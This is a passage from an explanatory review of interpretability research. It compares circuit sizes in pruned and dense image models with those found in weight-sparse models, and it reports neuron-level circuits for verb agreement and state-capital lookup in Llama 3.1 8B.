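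Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they divided more cleanly into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Zhang's measure of modularity rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 after 70% pruning and 1.03 after 90%. The circuits did not shrink, however, which suggests that more modular weights do not mean simpler decisions.

Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", and avoided several of the problems that Drori found. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang limited the rescaling step, which prevented a few nodes from gaining too much influence. Zhang also compared circuits only at the same level of agreement with their models, because a circuit that agrees less can be smaller.

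In the dense model, the average class circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000. In the pruned models, it was larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Further training alone accounted for some of this increase, and pruning added more. Without the limit on rescaling, the pruned circuits could look smaller than the dense ones.

The circuits had about three times fewer weights after 70% pruning and nine times fewer after 90%. But deleting weights without regard to the circuits would have reduced them by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the reduction is not evidence of a simpler computation. Edge counts can mislead when one of the models being compared has had most of its edges removed.

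A separate experiment suggests that the circuits identify weights that matter for their classes. After pruning without further training, accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in the probability of the correct class caused by the main pruning method. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

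### Why sparse training may differ

Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity constraint can organise a network's computation around the constraint, while pruning deletes weights from a computation that developed without it. If dense training has spread a concept over four channels, deleting small weights damages some of the connections but does not move the concept into one channel. The pruning methods Zhang used also rank weights regardless of which class they serve, so they do not tend to separate the classes.

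Two other results are consistent with this. Zhang cites an earlier study in which networks trained to form clusters had smaller class circuits. Yan and colleagues split the dense weight matrices of trained language models into sparse factors, which creates new units instead of keeping the old ones as pruning does. At the same overall accuracy, they needed fewer edges and units than rival methods to reproduce a behaviour. A control using exact factors without zeros did not show this advantage in circuit size, so the sparse connections seem to matter.

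The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the studies differ in many other ways. Gao and colleagues kept about 1 weight in 1,000 in their sparsest language models, while Zhang kept at least 1 in 10 in an image classifier. The distinction between training and pruning is also unclear. The weight-sparse language models started out dense and became sparse gradually during training. Frankle and Bau reset the remaining weights to values from early in training after each round of pruning, then trained the network again. The network could therefore reorganise, yet the number of interpretable units did not rise. Training Zhang's vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would be a more direct test.

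### Small circuits in dense models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML, 2026) challenges a common justification for sparse training, which is that the neurons of dense language models are too entangled to use as units of explanation. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights, on sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is".

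They measure how strongly the model prefers the right form of the verb. If $p(M)$ is the preference of the full model, $p(C)$ the preference with only circuit $C$ active, and $p(\varnothing)$ the preference with every candidate neuron at its average, their measure of faithfulness is

$$\frac{p(C) - p(\varnothing)}{p(M) - p(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit accounts for the whole preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to 1, and switching those neurons off removed almost all of the preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

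Earlier studies had found much larger circuits in dense models, partly because they used the output channels of each feedforward layer as units. These channels mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state a given city is in. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and could change the answer by altering the neurons' activations.

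Their method ranks neurons by estimated influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, which allows less freedom for producing a circuit that the model doesn't use than training a switch for every node. But they also set the other neurons to their averages, and a high score on their measure does not prove that the circuit works as it does in the full model. A nonsense task like Drori's would also be a useful check on this method.

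The result weakens the claim that only specially trained networks have small circuits, but the circuit sizes are not directly comparable with those of weight-sparse models. All the attention heads stay on in the 200-neuron circuits, while Gao and colleagues also had to account for attention. Each neuron in the dense model still has thousands of incoming and outgoing weights. A reader can identify which neurons matter for verb agreement, but tracing how they influence one another is much harder than following the nine edges of the string-closing circuit.
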